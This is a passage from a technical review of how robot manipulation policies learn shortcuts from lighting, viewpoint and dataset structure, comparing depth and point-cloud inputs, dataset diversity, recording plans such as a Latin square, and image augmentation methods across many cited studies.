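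The choice of depth camera clearly affected how often 3D Diffusion Policy succeeded. Murooka and colleagues compared a stereo camera, the RealSense D455, with a time-of-flight camera, the Femto Bolt. The stereo camera produced noisy points even in empty space, and the robot succeeded less often with it. Ze and colleagues had also used a time-of-flight camera, so their good results on a real robot may not carry over to a cheaper or noisier sensor.

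### When poor depth is worse than none

The strongest evidence against relying on point clouds comes from Han and colleagues. They trained a real arm on five tasks with 200 demonstrations each, using ZED Mini stereo cameras, and changed only the form of the policy's visual input. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts.

| Input | Banana into container | Toast into toaster | Hang plastic cup | Hang steel cup | Hang glass cup | All tasks |
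|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 43% |
| RGB-D image | 14 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 41% |
| Point cloud, PointNet | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 14% |
| Point cloud, network from 3D Diffusion Policy | 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 27% |
| Image features placed in 3D | 13 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 45% |
| Stereo pair, without computed depth | 16 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 3 | 59% |

The better point-cloud policy scored 16 points lower than the colour-image policy, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 29. It performed almost as well on the banana but much worse on the steel cup and the toast, which has to fit into a narrow slot. Polished steel reflects its surroundings, and a stereo camera may match the reflections instead of the surface. Glass is even harder because the camera mostly picks up whatever is behind it, and in one example the glass cup was missing from the point cloud. Projecting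 infrared light would not solve this, because much of that light also passes through the glass or bounces away from the sensor.

Point clouds also did worse in simulation, where the depth was perfect, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The colour-image policy averaged 68% over fourteen combinations of task and number of demonstrations, and the better point-cloud policy averaged 53%. This seems to contradict the simulations of Ze and colleagues, in which point clouds did almost twice as well as images. One likely reason is that Han and colleagues gave their colour-image policy features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on ordinary photographs, while the point-cloud policy had no comparable pretraining. They also used 100 to 300 demonstrations per task, whereas Ze and colleagues used ten.

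The policy that places image features in 3D provides better evidence about depth noise, because it also uses a pretrained image network. It beat the colour-image policy by about 9 points in simulation but only 2 on the real robot. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it is consistent with errors in measured depth cancelling most of the benefit.

More computation can improve the depth measurements, but it takes time. Han and colleagues tested a real robot using depth from FoundationStereo, a large pretrained network for stereo images, and the arm moved the banana successfully in only 1 of 20 attempts. They attribute this both to the delay, which left the robot acting on an outdated view of the scene, and to errors in the depth.

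The experiments did not change the lighting, so they show how much performance can drop under normal conditions after switching to point clouds, but not whether the switch protects against lighting changes. With figures like these, a colour-image policy would have to lose 16 points under new lighting before the colourless policy matched it, and several policies on LIBERO-Plus lost less than that.

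Errors in depth could bring the lighting shortcut back. Suppose morning sun on the kitchen counter leaves a hole in the infrared sensor's depth readings that is absent in the evening. If all the clean mugs were recorded in the morning, the hole would predict the shelf as reliably as daylight does, and a policy without colour input could learn to sort mugs by it. No study described here tested for this, but anyone who records demonstrations near a window could check whether the missing points differ between sessions.

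### Depth estimated from colour images

A robot without a depth camera can estimate depth from an ordinary image. Davies, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Spatially Visual Perception for End-to-End Robotic Learning*, used Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates the distance of each pixel. The estimate still depends on the lighting because it comes from the same colour image. It helps only if the depth network handles unfamiliar lighting better than the robot policy does, which is plausible because the network was trained on many more images.

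They recorded demonstrations at a fixed camera exposure of 120 and tested the robot at ten exposures from 10 to 170. (They give the unit as milliseconds, but a camera that takes 30 images a second cannot expose each one for 170 milliseconds.) Because they set the exposure by hand, the camera could not correct the brightness, which the camera in Cowling's experiment apparently did. Lowering the exposure from 120 to 10 multiplies pixel values by about 0.32, according to the simplified camera formula.

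Besides adding depth, they developed AugBlender, which randomly distorts the colours and tones of the training images. They tested each combination 20 to 50 times per exposure. The table shows the average success over all ten exposures.

| Task | Diffusion Policy | With depth | With AugBlender | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three coloured cups in order | 23% | 26% | 40% | 88% |
| Pick the small block | 43% | 72% | 68% | 82% |
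| Pick the big block | 47% | 76% | 66% | 83% |

(The paper prints 78% for depth alone on the last task, but its ten results average 76%.)

Depth alone helped considerably with the blocks but hardly at all with the cups, which the robot had to stack in a particular order of colours. With depth alone, it never stacked the cups successfully at exposures of 80 or below. With depth and AugBlender together, it succeeded in 62% of attempts at the darkest exposure and at least 88% at every other exposure. This is probably because AugBlender distorts the colours in training but leaves the depth unchanged, so colour becomes less reliable and the policy has to learn to use depth. Without AugBlender, the policy can keep relying on colour during training even when depth is available.

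Davies and colleagues also recorded demonstrations at exposures from 50 to 160, expecting more varied images to help. The resulting policy averaged 15%, 41% and 44% on the three tasks, no better than the original. They suspect they recorded too few demonstrations at each exposure.

### When the task needs colour

A coffee stain has almost no thickness, so a clean mug and a stained one produce the same colourless point cloud. A robot that receives only this cloud can pick up either mug, but under any lighting it can do no better than chance at deciding whether to put the mug on the shelf or in the sink. Removing colour protects a policy against lighting only in tasks where shape and position alone determine the action.

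When Zhu and colleagues tested policies on depth alone, they had to leave out the tasks from RLBench, one of their two simulators, because those tasks vary the colours of objects, which depth does not record. They recommend combining colour and coordinates, which keeps the information these tasks need but lets lighting affect the policy's input again. Ze and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a robot to put a yellow cube in a bowl in a cluttered real scene. With colour added to the points, the robot picked up the yellow cube about as well as it did without colour, but it struggled with cubes of other colours.

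### Shortcuts in the geometry

Depth can also contain spurious correlations. If someone nudges the camera 2 cm backwards between the clean-mug session and the stained-mug session, almost every value in the depth image changes by about 2 cm, which is as easy to detect as a change of light. Converting the image into a point cloud in the robot's coordinates removes the difference, but only if someone measures the camera's new position. Otherwise the whole cloud shifts by 2 cm and still identifies the session.

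Even with perfect calibration, a point cloud partly reveals the camera's viewpoint, because a camera measures only the surfaces that face it. A camera to the left of a mug, for example, doesn't record the mug's right side. In the experiment where Xing and colleagues filmed one bag from the left and another from the right, a point-cloud policy could probably have told the cameras apart by which surfaces were missing.

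The robustness of point clouds to new viewpoints depends partly on work people do outside the policy. When Ze and colleagues moved the camera slightly, they transformed the points by hand and adjusted the cropping box. They expect large changes of view to remain difficult. The policy in *Point Cloud Models Improve Visual Robustness in Robotic Learners* needs its irrelevant points pruned again for each new viewpoint and would probably fail with a moving camera.

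A fixed table height can mislead a policy as well. If every mug in the demonstrations stands on the same counter, "lower the gripper to 4 cm above the usual counter height" predicts the recorded actions as well as "lower the gripper to the mug". On a higher table, a policy that follows the first rule drives the gripper into the surface, even though the depth camera measured the table correctly. Something similar may have happened in the experiments of Davies and colleagues, where the blocks started in nearly the same places in every demonstration. The researchers concluded that the policies relied too much on the position of the robot's own arm. The policies had trouble telling the large block from the small one and handling slightly different starting positions.

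*FP3* (2025) provides further evidence that removing colour isn't enough. It describes a large policy that takes 3D input, trained first on many robot recordings and then on 80 demonstrations of a new task. This policy succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new surroundings, while 3D Diffusion Policy failed almost completely. Colour and visible light can't have caused that failure directly, because 3D Diffusion Policy normally receives neither. *FP3* attributes its better results to the amount of training data and model size as well as the 3D input.

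## Do larger datasets remove shortcuts?

More data removes a shortcut only if the new recordings break the link between the irrelevant feature and the action. If someone records another thousand clean mugs in the morning and another thousand stained ones in the evening, the kitchen robot can still use the lamp to sort them. Large robot datasets are more varied than that, but much of their variety comes from combining smaller collections, each with its own rooms and tasks, which creates new correlations between rooms and tasks.

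### How Open X-Embodiment is put together

The recordings in Open X-Embodiment come from 22 types of robot, according to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). Research groups made these recordings independently, so each sub-dataset typically has its own robot, room, camera positions and short list of tasks. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 sub-datasets, chosen for quality, that developers have used to train several policies, including OpenVLA and π0.

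They took the first image of each recording and used two pretrained networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to turn it into a list of numbers. The similarity of two images with lists *a* and *b* is then

*e*^(−*t*‖*a* − *b*‖²),

which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant *t* sets how quickly it falls. The diversity of a sub-dataset is 1 divided by the average similarity of its own images. The disparity between sub-datasets is 1 divided by the average similarity of images from different sub-datasets.

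Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than common collections of photographs. Even DROID, whose makers aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The size of that gap is partly an effect of the formula, so the ranking is more informative than the ratios. With *t* = 20, the value used here, raising the squared distance between every pair of images from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the diversity by *e*^10, or about 22,000. Near-duplicates also dominate the average. If one pair in ten is almost identical, the diversity cannot be much above 10, however different the other pairs are.

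The disparity results depend on *t*. At low values, where distant images also count, the robot sub-datasets were more alike than the photograph collections, because most of the sub-datasets show a tabletop in a room. At high values, where only close matches count, the robot sub-datasets were less alike than the photograph collections, because images from different sub-datasets rarely match closely. The robot data form separate clumps within a small region, a pattern Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

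The tasks hardly overlap either. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of the 27 sub-datasets (3.7%) share any task. The true overlap may be larger, because the analysis appears to identify tasks by the wording of their instructions, and two groups may word the same task differently. Still, a policy can usually identify an image's sub-dataset from the room, which narrows down the possible tasks without using the instruction.

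These measures describe the overall appearance of scenes and do not isolate lighting. They may understate differences in lighting, since DINOv2 is trained to give similar outputs for recoloured versions of the same photograph.

### Tying the viewpoint to the object

To find out whether fragmentation causes shortcuts, Xing and colleagues built small fragmented datasets in simulation. They used ten LIBERO tasks in which an arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and the instruction names that place. Each dataset had two sub-datasets, with different starting positions and different ranges of camera angles. For the test, they swapped the camera ranges between the two groups of positions.

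They trained Diffusion Policy, which received no instruction, and MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, from scratch. They also fine-tuned the pretrained π0. The degree of shortcut learning is the average of the scores that people gave after watching videos of the attempts:

- 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the camera angle in training
- 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, for example if it reached midway between two objects
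- 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed

In the most fragmented settings, all three policies relied on the shortcut and never succeeded in the swapped conditions. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut and raised success above zero. More bowl positions per sub-dataset helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this exception to the missing instruction. That is plausible, but the policies also differ in design and were tested under different settings.

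Large-scale pretraining didn't stop π0 from learning a new shortcut from a small, correlated dataset, which is the most direct evidence here on whether size helps. It is less clear how easily this happens in practice, because Xing and colleagues deliberately searched for camera angles at which each policy switched between relying on the shortcut and ignoring it. Widening a range of angles also brings the training views closer to the test view, so some of the gain in success may come from the test images being more familiar.

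### When more variety makes things worse

In another simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own. MiniVLA's success in the swapped conditions fell to zero, although the test positions and viewpoints stayed the same.

When ten tasks share only two viewpoints, the policy still has to find the bowl or use the instruction to tell apart the tasks filmed from the same viewpoint. When each task has its own viewpoint, the policy can identify the task from the camera angle alone. The second dataset has five times as many viewpoints and would seem more varied by that measure, even though its viewpoints reveal more about the task.

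A laboratory could easily make the same mistake with lighting. If it records one task on a sunny Monday, another on a cloudy Tuesday and a third on Wednesday evening, its dataset will contain three kinds of light, but each will appear with only one task.

### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the real-robot dataset described at the start, in which the left camera filmed only the tissue bag and the right camera only the snack bag. They added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, and fine-tuned π0 again.

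| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |

With the reported ten trials per condition, success across the two swapped conditions would have risen from 4 to 15 out of 20. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 0.1% of the time.

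Even with the new recordings, the tissue bag still appeared only on the left camera and the snack bag only on the right. A policy could have fitted every recording by using the instruction for the third object and the camera for the two bags. If the three objects had equally many recordings, the camera would still provide two-thirds of a bit of information about the object, compared with one bit before. Once π0 had to use the instruction for one object, it apparently used it for the others as well, so a policy can stop relying on a correlation that hasn't completely disappeared.

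However, this is a single experiment with three objects, and it has no control that trained π0 on the same number of extra recordings without the bridge. Some of the improvement could come from the additional data alone.

None of these experiments changed the lighting. Lighting might well behave like viewpoint, because both affect the whole image, but this is an inference. Xing and colleagues also did not retrain a policy on a rearranged Open X-Embodiment, so it is unknown how many of the shortcuts learned from the full collection would disappear if the data were better connected. They point out that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, two more recent policies, relied largely on their own, more controlled recordings. This fits their explanation, but the developers may have had other reasons to avoid the public data, such as its uneven quality.

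### More environments or more recordings?

In simulations by Xie and colleagues, raising the number of training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest generalisation gap from 0.4 to below 0.1. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Their pick-and-place task always used 2,000, which is 400 per environment with 5 environments and 20 with 100. The improvement therefore came from the variety of environments. Success in the training environments fell slightly as their number increased.

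Each environment had randomly chosen lighting, textures and positions, so lighting did not systematically correlate with any action. The result is therefore better evidence that variety helps with unfamiliar images than that it removes shortcuts.

Xie and colleagues trained a real robot on 115,000 demonstrations, only 35.2% of which came from the setting where they tested it. The rest showed other places and skills, such as opening a fridge. When they left these out, success fell under the changed conditions. They then cut the mixed dataset to the size of the test-setting data alone. Under most changes, the policy trained on this smaller mix did about as well as the one trained only in the test setting. With new distracting objects, however, it succeeded in only 44.4% of trials, while the policy trained only in the test setting succeeded in 75.0%. Recordings of other tasks can thus make a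 policy more robust, but they do not fully replace recordings of the task itself.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* measured the effect of variety outside the laboratory. The researchers used hand-held grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations in many real places and tested the resulting policies in over 15,000 robot trials. In two main tasks, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug or placed a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each attempt, with 1 as the maximum, in places and with objects that were absent from training. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

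1 − score = *β* × *N*^*α*,

where *N* is the number of training environments, each with its own object, and *α* is negative. For the mouse task, the score was about 0.93 with 32 environments, and the fitted curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191. Each doubling of the number of environments therefore removes roughly 30% of the remaining shortfall. Each curve rests on only six points, and the researchers did not test the prediction.

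More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per environment. For two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people spent one afternoon collecting 50 demonstrations per task in each of 32 environments. In new places, the robot then succeeded in 87.5% of towel trials and 90% of charger trials. Pretraining was essential too. On the water task, a policy scored 0.90 when its image network started from DINOv2 and 0.03 when it started from random weights.

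The recipe calls for one object per environment, so each object appears in only one place. This does little harm when the robot does the same thing with every object, because the place gives no information about what to do. In the kitchen, where clean and stained mugs go to different destinations, the same recipe could teach the robot to sort mugs by room. Each policy in this study performed a single task, so the results don't show that more environments would prevent this shortcut.

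### Varied training data in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues created varied training data for LIBERO-Plus by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the attempts that still succeeded. They made 4,000 recordings for each of five kinds of change (background, lighting, camera, instruction wording and image noise) and 2,400 with extra objects. After further training on these recordings, the average success rate of their OpenVLA-OFT policy rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

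| Change in the test | Before | After | Varied in the new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |
| Arm's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |

The policy still did poorly with new starting positions of the arm, which the additional data did not include. The large camera gain warrants some caution because the new training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees. The experiment did not include a comparison with equally long training on unvaried data, so it doesn't show how much of each gain came from the variety.

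The new recordings changed how the scenes looked but kept the original movements, so each scene presumably still had its usual target. A policy trained on them can still infer the target from the scene, as OpenVLA-OFT apparently did when it succeeded without an instruction. More than 20,000 extra recordings can therefore make a policy much more robust to a new camera angle without removing this shortcut.

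### Newer policies still learn shortcuts

By 2026, developers had trained policies on much more data, and π0.5 lost less than a point under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus. But a policy that is robust to new lighting can still learn a shortcut when fine-tuned on correlated recordings. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning six pretrained policies, including π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, each on 300 demonstrations in simulation in which two parts of the instruction always went together.

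In one case, the blue object was always a star and the red one always a cup. The researchers then asked for a blue cup in a scene that contained only a blue star and a red cup. They counted how often the robot went for the object of the right colour (*N*₁) and how often for the right kind of object (*N*₂), and calculated

(*N*₁ − *N*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂).

The average over many such pairings was positive for all six policies, ranging from 17.5% for OpenVLA-OFT to 57.3% for π0.5. A score of 57.3% means that π0.5 followed the colour in about 79% of the attempts in which it followed either word.

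No blue cup existed, so neither choice was wrong and the test shows only a preference. The verb tests did have a right answer. Suppose a robot has always pulled cars and grasped spheres in training, and is then told to grasp a car. When they fell back on a training habit, five of the six policies pulled the car more often than they grasped the sphere. The measure leaves out successful attempts, so it doesn't show how common these errors were.

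These policies favour colour when they choose an object, so they could fail under a coloured lamp, which changes the colours in the image. Qi and colleagues did not vary the lighting, so this remains an open question.

They also used the results to decide which demonstrations to record, devoting more of a fixed total to the parts of the instruction that policies tend to neglect, such as verbs and sizes. When all five parts varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way gave better results than 800 chosen by the other strategies. But when only verb and size varied, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of attempts with this strategy and 68% with randomly chosen combinations.

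### Covering values instead of combinations

A small laboratory cannot record every combination of conditions. With five factors and four values of each, there are already 1,024. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested whether it is enough to record every value at least once. They compared several ways of choosing the combinations:

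- **Diagonal** changes all factors at once, so each value appears in only one combination.
- **L** starts from a base setting and changes one factor at a time, always returning to the base.
- **Stair** also changes one factor at a time but continues from the latest setting.

In tests with a real robot that put a fork into a container, the researchers varied the type and position of the fork, the container, and the height and texture of the table. L and Stair each needed 16 combinations, with ten demonstrations of each. The researchers trained policies on these demonstrations together with BridgeData V2, a large public dataset, and tested them in two new kitchens. Stair succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, L in 24, and a policy trained on 160 demonstrations of a single setting in only one. Without BridgeData V2, Stair succeeded in none and L in 11. The large outside dataset thus helped a lot, but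 only when combined with varied demonstrations of the task.

Policies combined some factors more easily than others. With L, the robot succeeded in 8 of 9 new combinations of fork type and table texture, but only 2 of 9 new combinations of fork position and table height. Fork position and table height both change how the robot has to move, and such factors need denser coverage in the training data than purely visual ones.

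Evidence also conflicts on the effect of changing several things at once. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, two new conditions together were usually no harder than the harder of the two alone. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success more than their separate effects would predict. Including some combined changes in the recordings is therefore safer than varying one factor at a time.

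Gao and colleagues' robot always did the same task, so it made little difference whether a tablecloth was paired with a particular fork. If the object determines where the robot should put it, the data collection plan also has to keep lighting from being correlated with the object.

### A recording plan for a small laboratory

Suppose the kitchen has four kinds of light, four places for a mug and four mugs: a white and a blue one that are clean, and a white and a blue one that are stained. Using both colours for both conditions prevents the robot from sorting by the colour of the mug. There are 64 combinations, but the laboratory has time to set up only 16. It can arrange them in a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column:

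| Place | Daylight | Ceiling lamp | Side lamp | Both lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front left | white clean | blue clean | white stained | blue stained |
| Front right | blue clean | white stained | blue stained | white clean |
| Back left | white stained | blue stained | white clean | blue clean |
| Back right | blue stained | white clean | blue clean | white stained |

Recording each set-up ten times gives 160 recordings, as many as Gao and colleagues used for each strategy. Each mug appears equally often in every light and every place, and each place appears equally often in every light. Therefore, neither the light alone nor the place alone predicts where the mug should go, and the light does not predict where the mug is.

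The next table compares this plan with the others. For each light, it shows the percentage of recordings that contain a stained mug, assuming the same number of recordings of each set-up. Diagonal, L and Stair use the order of values in the square's top row and first column. Stair changes the light first, then the mug, then the place.

| Plan | Set-ups | Daylight | Ceiling lamp | Side lamp | Both lamps |
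|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| L | 10 | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stair | 10 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Latin square | 16 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All combinations | 64 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The correlation between light and destination disappears only where the percentage is the same in every column. With L, the robot never sees a stained mug under a lamp, so it can learn to choose the shelf whenever it sees lamplight. Alternating clean and stained mugs in the list changes Stair's row to 0%, 67%, 33% and 67%, which weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it. Stair did best in the new kitchens, so a plan that covers many conditions well can still be poor at preventing shortcuts.

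In the square, light and place together still identify the mug, because each cell contains only one. A policy could memorise that a mug at the front left in daylight goes on the shelf. This rule is more complicated than one based on light alone, and it can be tested for with the unused combinations. If a stained mug stands at the front left in daylight, a robot that relies on the memorised rule will take it to the shelf. If mugs are quick to move and only the lighting takes time to change, it is better to record all 16 pairings of mug and place in each light, two or three times each, so that light and place no longer identify the mug and the total stays at 160 recordings.

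Recording a separate session under each light also protects against unnoticed changes. If someone bumps the camera between sessions, the new viewpoint appears with every mug and every place, so it doesn't predict the destination. It is usually better to keep a condition fixed if the laboratory can control it permanently, as with camera position. Xie and colleagues found that the generalisation gap grew quickly as the range of camera positions widened.

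A laboratory that already has 50 recordings of clean mugs made in the morning and 50 of stained mugs made in the evening can keep them and add ten of stained mugs in the morning and ten of clean mugs in the evening. If each new recording is sampled five times as often as each old one during training, all four combinations carry equal weight. But repeating recordings adds no new mug positions or movements, so recording more of the missing combinations is better if there is time.

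## Does altering the training images help?

Augmentation means altering the images in a recording while keeping the recorded actions. If the kitchen robot's demonstrations show every clean mug in daylight and every stained one in lamplight, software could make a daylight and a lamplight version of each recording. The light would then no longer predict the mug's destination. In the earlier notation, the software replaces *v* with a value chosen independently of *u* and keeps *y* the same.

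Altering the training images helps only if the correct action stays the same. If the instruction is "put the red mug on the shelf" and a random change of hue turns the mug blue, the recorded movement now takes a blue mug to the shelf in response to the word "red". Enough examples like this will teach the policy to ignore colour words. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, so the recorded movement goes the wrong way. Darkening an image too much can hide details the task depends on, such as a coffee stain.

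The edit also has to be large enough to hide the original value. Under the yellowish lamp from earlier, a grey worktop measures 117 in the blue channel, compared with 160 in daylight. If software multiplies the blue values of each image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the worktop ranges from 144 to 176 in daylight and from about 105 to 129 in lamplight, so its blue value still always identifies the light. With factors between 0.6 and 1.4, the ranges become 96 to 224 and 70 to 164. These overlap, but the best guess of the light from the worktop is still right about 74% of the time. Random changes of this kind weaken the correlation, whereas including a version of every recording under each light would remove it.

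### Crops and colour changes

The simplest methods are random crops, which cut a slightly smaller picture out of each image at a random position, and photometric distortions, which change the image's colours. Xie and colleagues trained versions of their real-robot policy with neither method, with each alone and with both. The success rates given earlier for this robot are for the policy trained with both. Their photometric distortion also added noise and blanked out random patches, so its benefits may not all come from the colour changes.

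Crops helped with several kinds of change, most of all new camera positions and new table textures. Photometric distortion also helped with new table textures, and in the simulator it helped with new textures on objects, tables and backgrounds.

A random crop shifts the whole scene within the image, much as a small camera movement would, so it makes sense that crops help with new camera positions. Xie and colleagues call the benefit for table textures surprising and do not explain it. Crops may help by stopping the network from memorising what particular pixels look like. If a scratch on the table always appears in the same place in the image, the network can use it as a landmark. Random crops move the scratch around, which favours features that the network can recognise anywhere, such as the shape of a can. This can only be part of the explanation, because the robot started each demonstration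 from a slightly different position, which already moved the scratch around. Crops also make individual recordings harder to memorise, because the network rarely receives exactly the same image twice. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Crops leave the colours as they were, so they cannot hide a yellow tint.

### Randomised simulation

A simulator can replay the same movement under any light and with any texture, with matching shadows and highlights. Domain randomisation means training on images varied in this way. Tobin, Fong and colleagues popularised the idea in 2017 with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They reasoned that if the simulated images vary enough, the network will treat a real image as one more variation, even if none of the simulated images is realistic.

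The Factor World experiments and the varied training data for LIBERO-Plus are both forms of domain randomisation. The drawback is that someone has to build a simulation of the task. A recording of a real kitchen doesn't include a renderer that can redraw the scene under different lighting, and the more elaborate methods try to supply one.

### Generated scenes

*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-generating model as the renderer. A vision-language model first describes the recorded scene and changes one attribute in the description, such as the background or the colour of an object. The video model then redraws the recording to match, following the outlines in the original frames so that the recorded movement still fits. When the edit turns a black bowl into a red one, the system also changes the instruction, which avoids the problem with colour words.

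They trained OpenVLA-OFT for the same number of steps on recorded demonstrations, redrawn ones or an equal mixture:

| Training data | Success on LIBERO | Success on a sample of LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| Equal mixture | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Redrawn only | 77.0% | 64.3% |

The low success with redrawn images alone suggests that they differ from the simulator's own images in ways that affect the policy. However, the policy trained only on redrawn images also had fewer demonstrations, 1,000 instead of 1,693. On two real robots, adding redrawn demonstrations raised success with objects in new colours from 0% to 42.9% on one and 47.5% on the other.

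On LIBERO-Plus, the mixture improved success by 22.5 points for new camera viewpoints and 7 points for new background textures. It did not improve success under changed lighting, although the edited descriptions often changed words about light. One reason may be that shadows have outlines too, and if the video model follows them, it will tend to leave a dark edge wherever the original shadow fell. OpenVLA-OFT also already performs well under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, which left little room for improvement.

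Redrawing each frame separately is slow, and the background can change from one frame to the next or differ between cameras. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) instead generates one new table surface and one panorama of the surroundings for a whole recording. Software then draws these from each camera's position in every frame and pastes the original pixels of the robot and the relevant objects on top.

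They fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,793 real demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. In the cleanest comparison, they replaced half of the demonstrations with altered versions, so the policy trained on the same number of movements as before. They also compared three larger training sets, which kept all the real recordings and added altered copies. RoboEngine is an older method that generates backgrounds frame by frame. The noise method disturbs the image outside the robot and the relevant objects. Each percentage comes from 150 attempts.

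| Training data | Original scene | Added distractors | Reflective steel table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half replaced by *Augmentron* | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| All real plus *Augmentron* | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| All real plus RoboEngine | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| All real plus noise | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

With distractors, replacing half the data raised success by 27 points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 37). This interval covers only chance variation between attempts, because Tandon and colleagues trained each policy once. They trained the last three policies longer than the first two, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable.

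The noise method did about as well as RoboEngine when distractors were present, and somewhat better in the other two conditions. An altered background therefore doesn't have to look realistic to be useful, which fits the reasoning behind domain randomisation. *Augmentron* did better than both, but it also added twice as many altered copies, so the quality of its images may not be the reason.

None of these tests changed the lighting. Pasting the original objects into a new scene weakens a shortcut based on the tablecloth much more than one based on the lamp, because the objects keep the tint of the light they were recorded under. A mug recorded under the evening lamp stays yellowish against any new background. If all the stained mugs were recorded under that lamp, the policy can still use the tint to sort them.

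Changing the backgrounds in training images may still help with unfamiliar lighting. *RoboAug* (2026) reports much steadier success than an older image-editing method, GenAug, under 20 unseen lighting conditions, although its training images contained no artificial lighting changes. But it also used a training objective that compares image regions, so the new backgrounds may explain only part of the improvement. *CRAFT* (2026) tests generated demonstrations against colour jitter, a form of photometric distortion, under blue, green, red and yellow light. The generated set contains 1,000 demonstrations, compared with 50 or 100 for jitter, so better results than jitter wouldn't be enough to show that the generated lighting was responsible. A separate policy trained with new object positions but no lighting changes is a better control.

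### Breaking a known shortcut

The studies of generated scenes mostly measure how well a policy copes with unfamiliar images, but Xing and colleagues used augmentation to counter shortcuts that they had created on purpose. They had filmed the tissue bag only from the left and the snack bag only from the right. To generate the missing view for every image, they used ZeroNVS, a network that estimates how a scene would look from another position. They then fine-tuned π0 on the enlarged dataset. In tests with the cameras swapped, this reduced the degree of shortcut learning from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised the success rate from 0.2 to 0.55.

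If each of the two swapped conditions had ten trials, success rose from 4 to 11 out of 20. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Newly recorded demonstrations of a third object had raised success to 0.75, but 20 trials are too few to show which method works better.

Generated views could also leave part of the shortcut in place. After the augmentation, each bag appears equally often from the left and from the right, so the viewpoint alone no longer identifies the task. But generated images usually contain small faults, such as blurred edges. If the network can recognise these, it can still learn that a real left view or a generated right view means the tissue bag. When the robot is in use, every image is real, so this rule again identifies the bag by viewpoint. The network may not learn the rule, which is more complicated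 than the original shortcut. Passing the original views through the generator as well is an easy safeguard, because both views then have similar faults.

The same problem arises if someone alters only the rarer kind of recording. If all the images with edited lighting show stained mugs, any trace of the editing predicts that the mug goes in the sink. Each kind of task should therefore have the same proportion of altered images.

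In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues tied the object to both the camera and the background. They filmed a banana from the left on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon from the right on a bare table, with 20 demonstrations of each. To break the link, they edited the images in three steps:

1. A segmentation network cut the objects out of the images to make a library of cut-outs.
2. An image-generating network removed the target object from each scene and filled in the background behind it.
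3. Software pasted the other object into the same place and put the original object elsewhere in the scene as a distractor.

The recorded movement now leads to the other object, so the instruction has to name that object. The degree of shortcut learning fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. In a similar experiment in the SIMPLER simulator, with 242 recordings of scenes from Bridge and RT-1, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.68.

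Xing and colleagues focused on the shortcut score rather than success because they had used a simplified editing process. Even with better editing, such swaps would probably not lead to high success, because the recorded action is no longer quite right when the new object needs a different grasp, as with a banana and a watermelon. The edited images can teach the robot which object to approach, but they may teach it the wrong way to close the gripper. Swapping objects of similar shape and size would avoid most of this problem.

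Neither experiment involved lighting. The equivalent test in the kitchen would swap the lighting between the morning and evening recordings, then check whether the robot still sorts mugs according to the lamp.

### Relighting a recording

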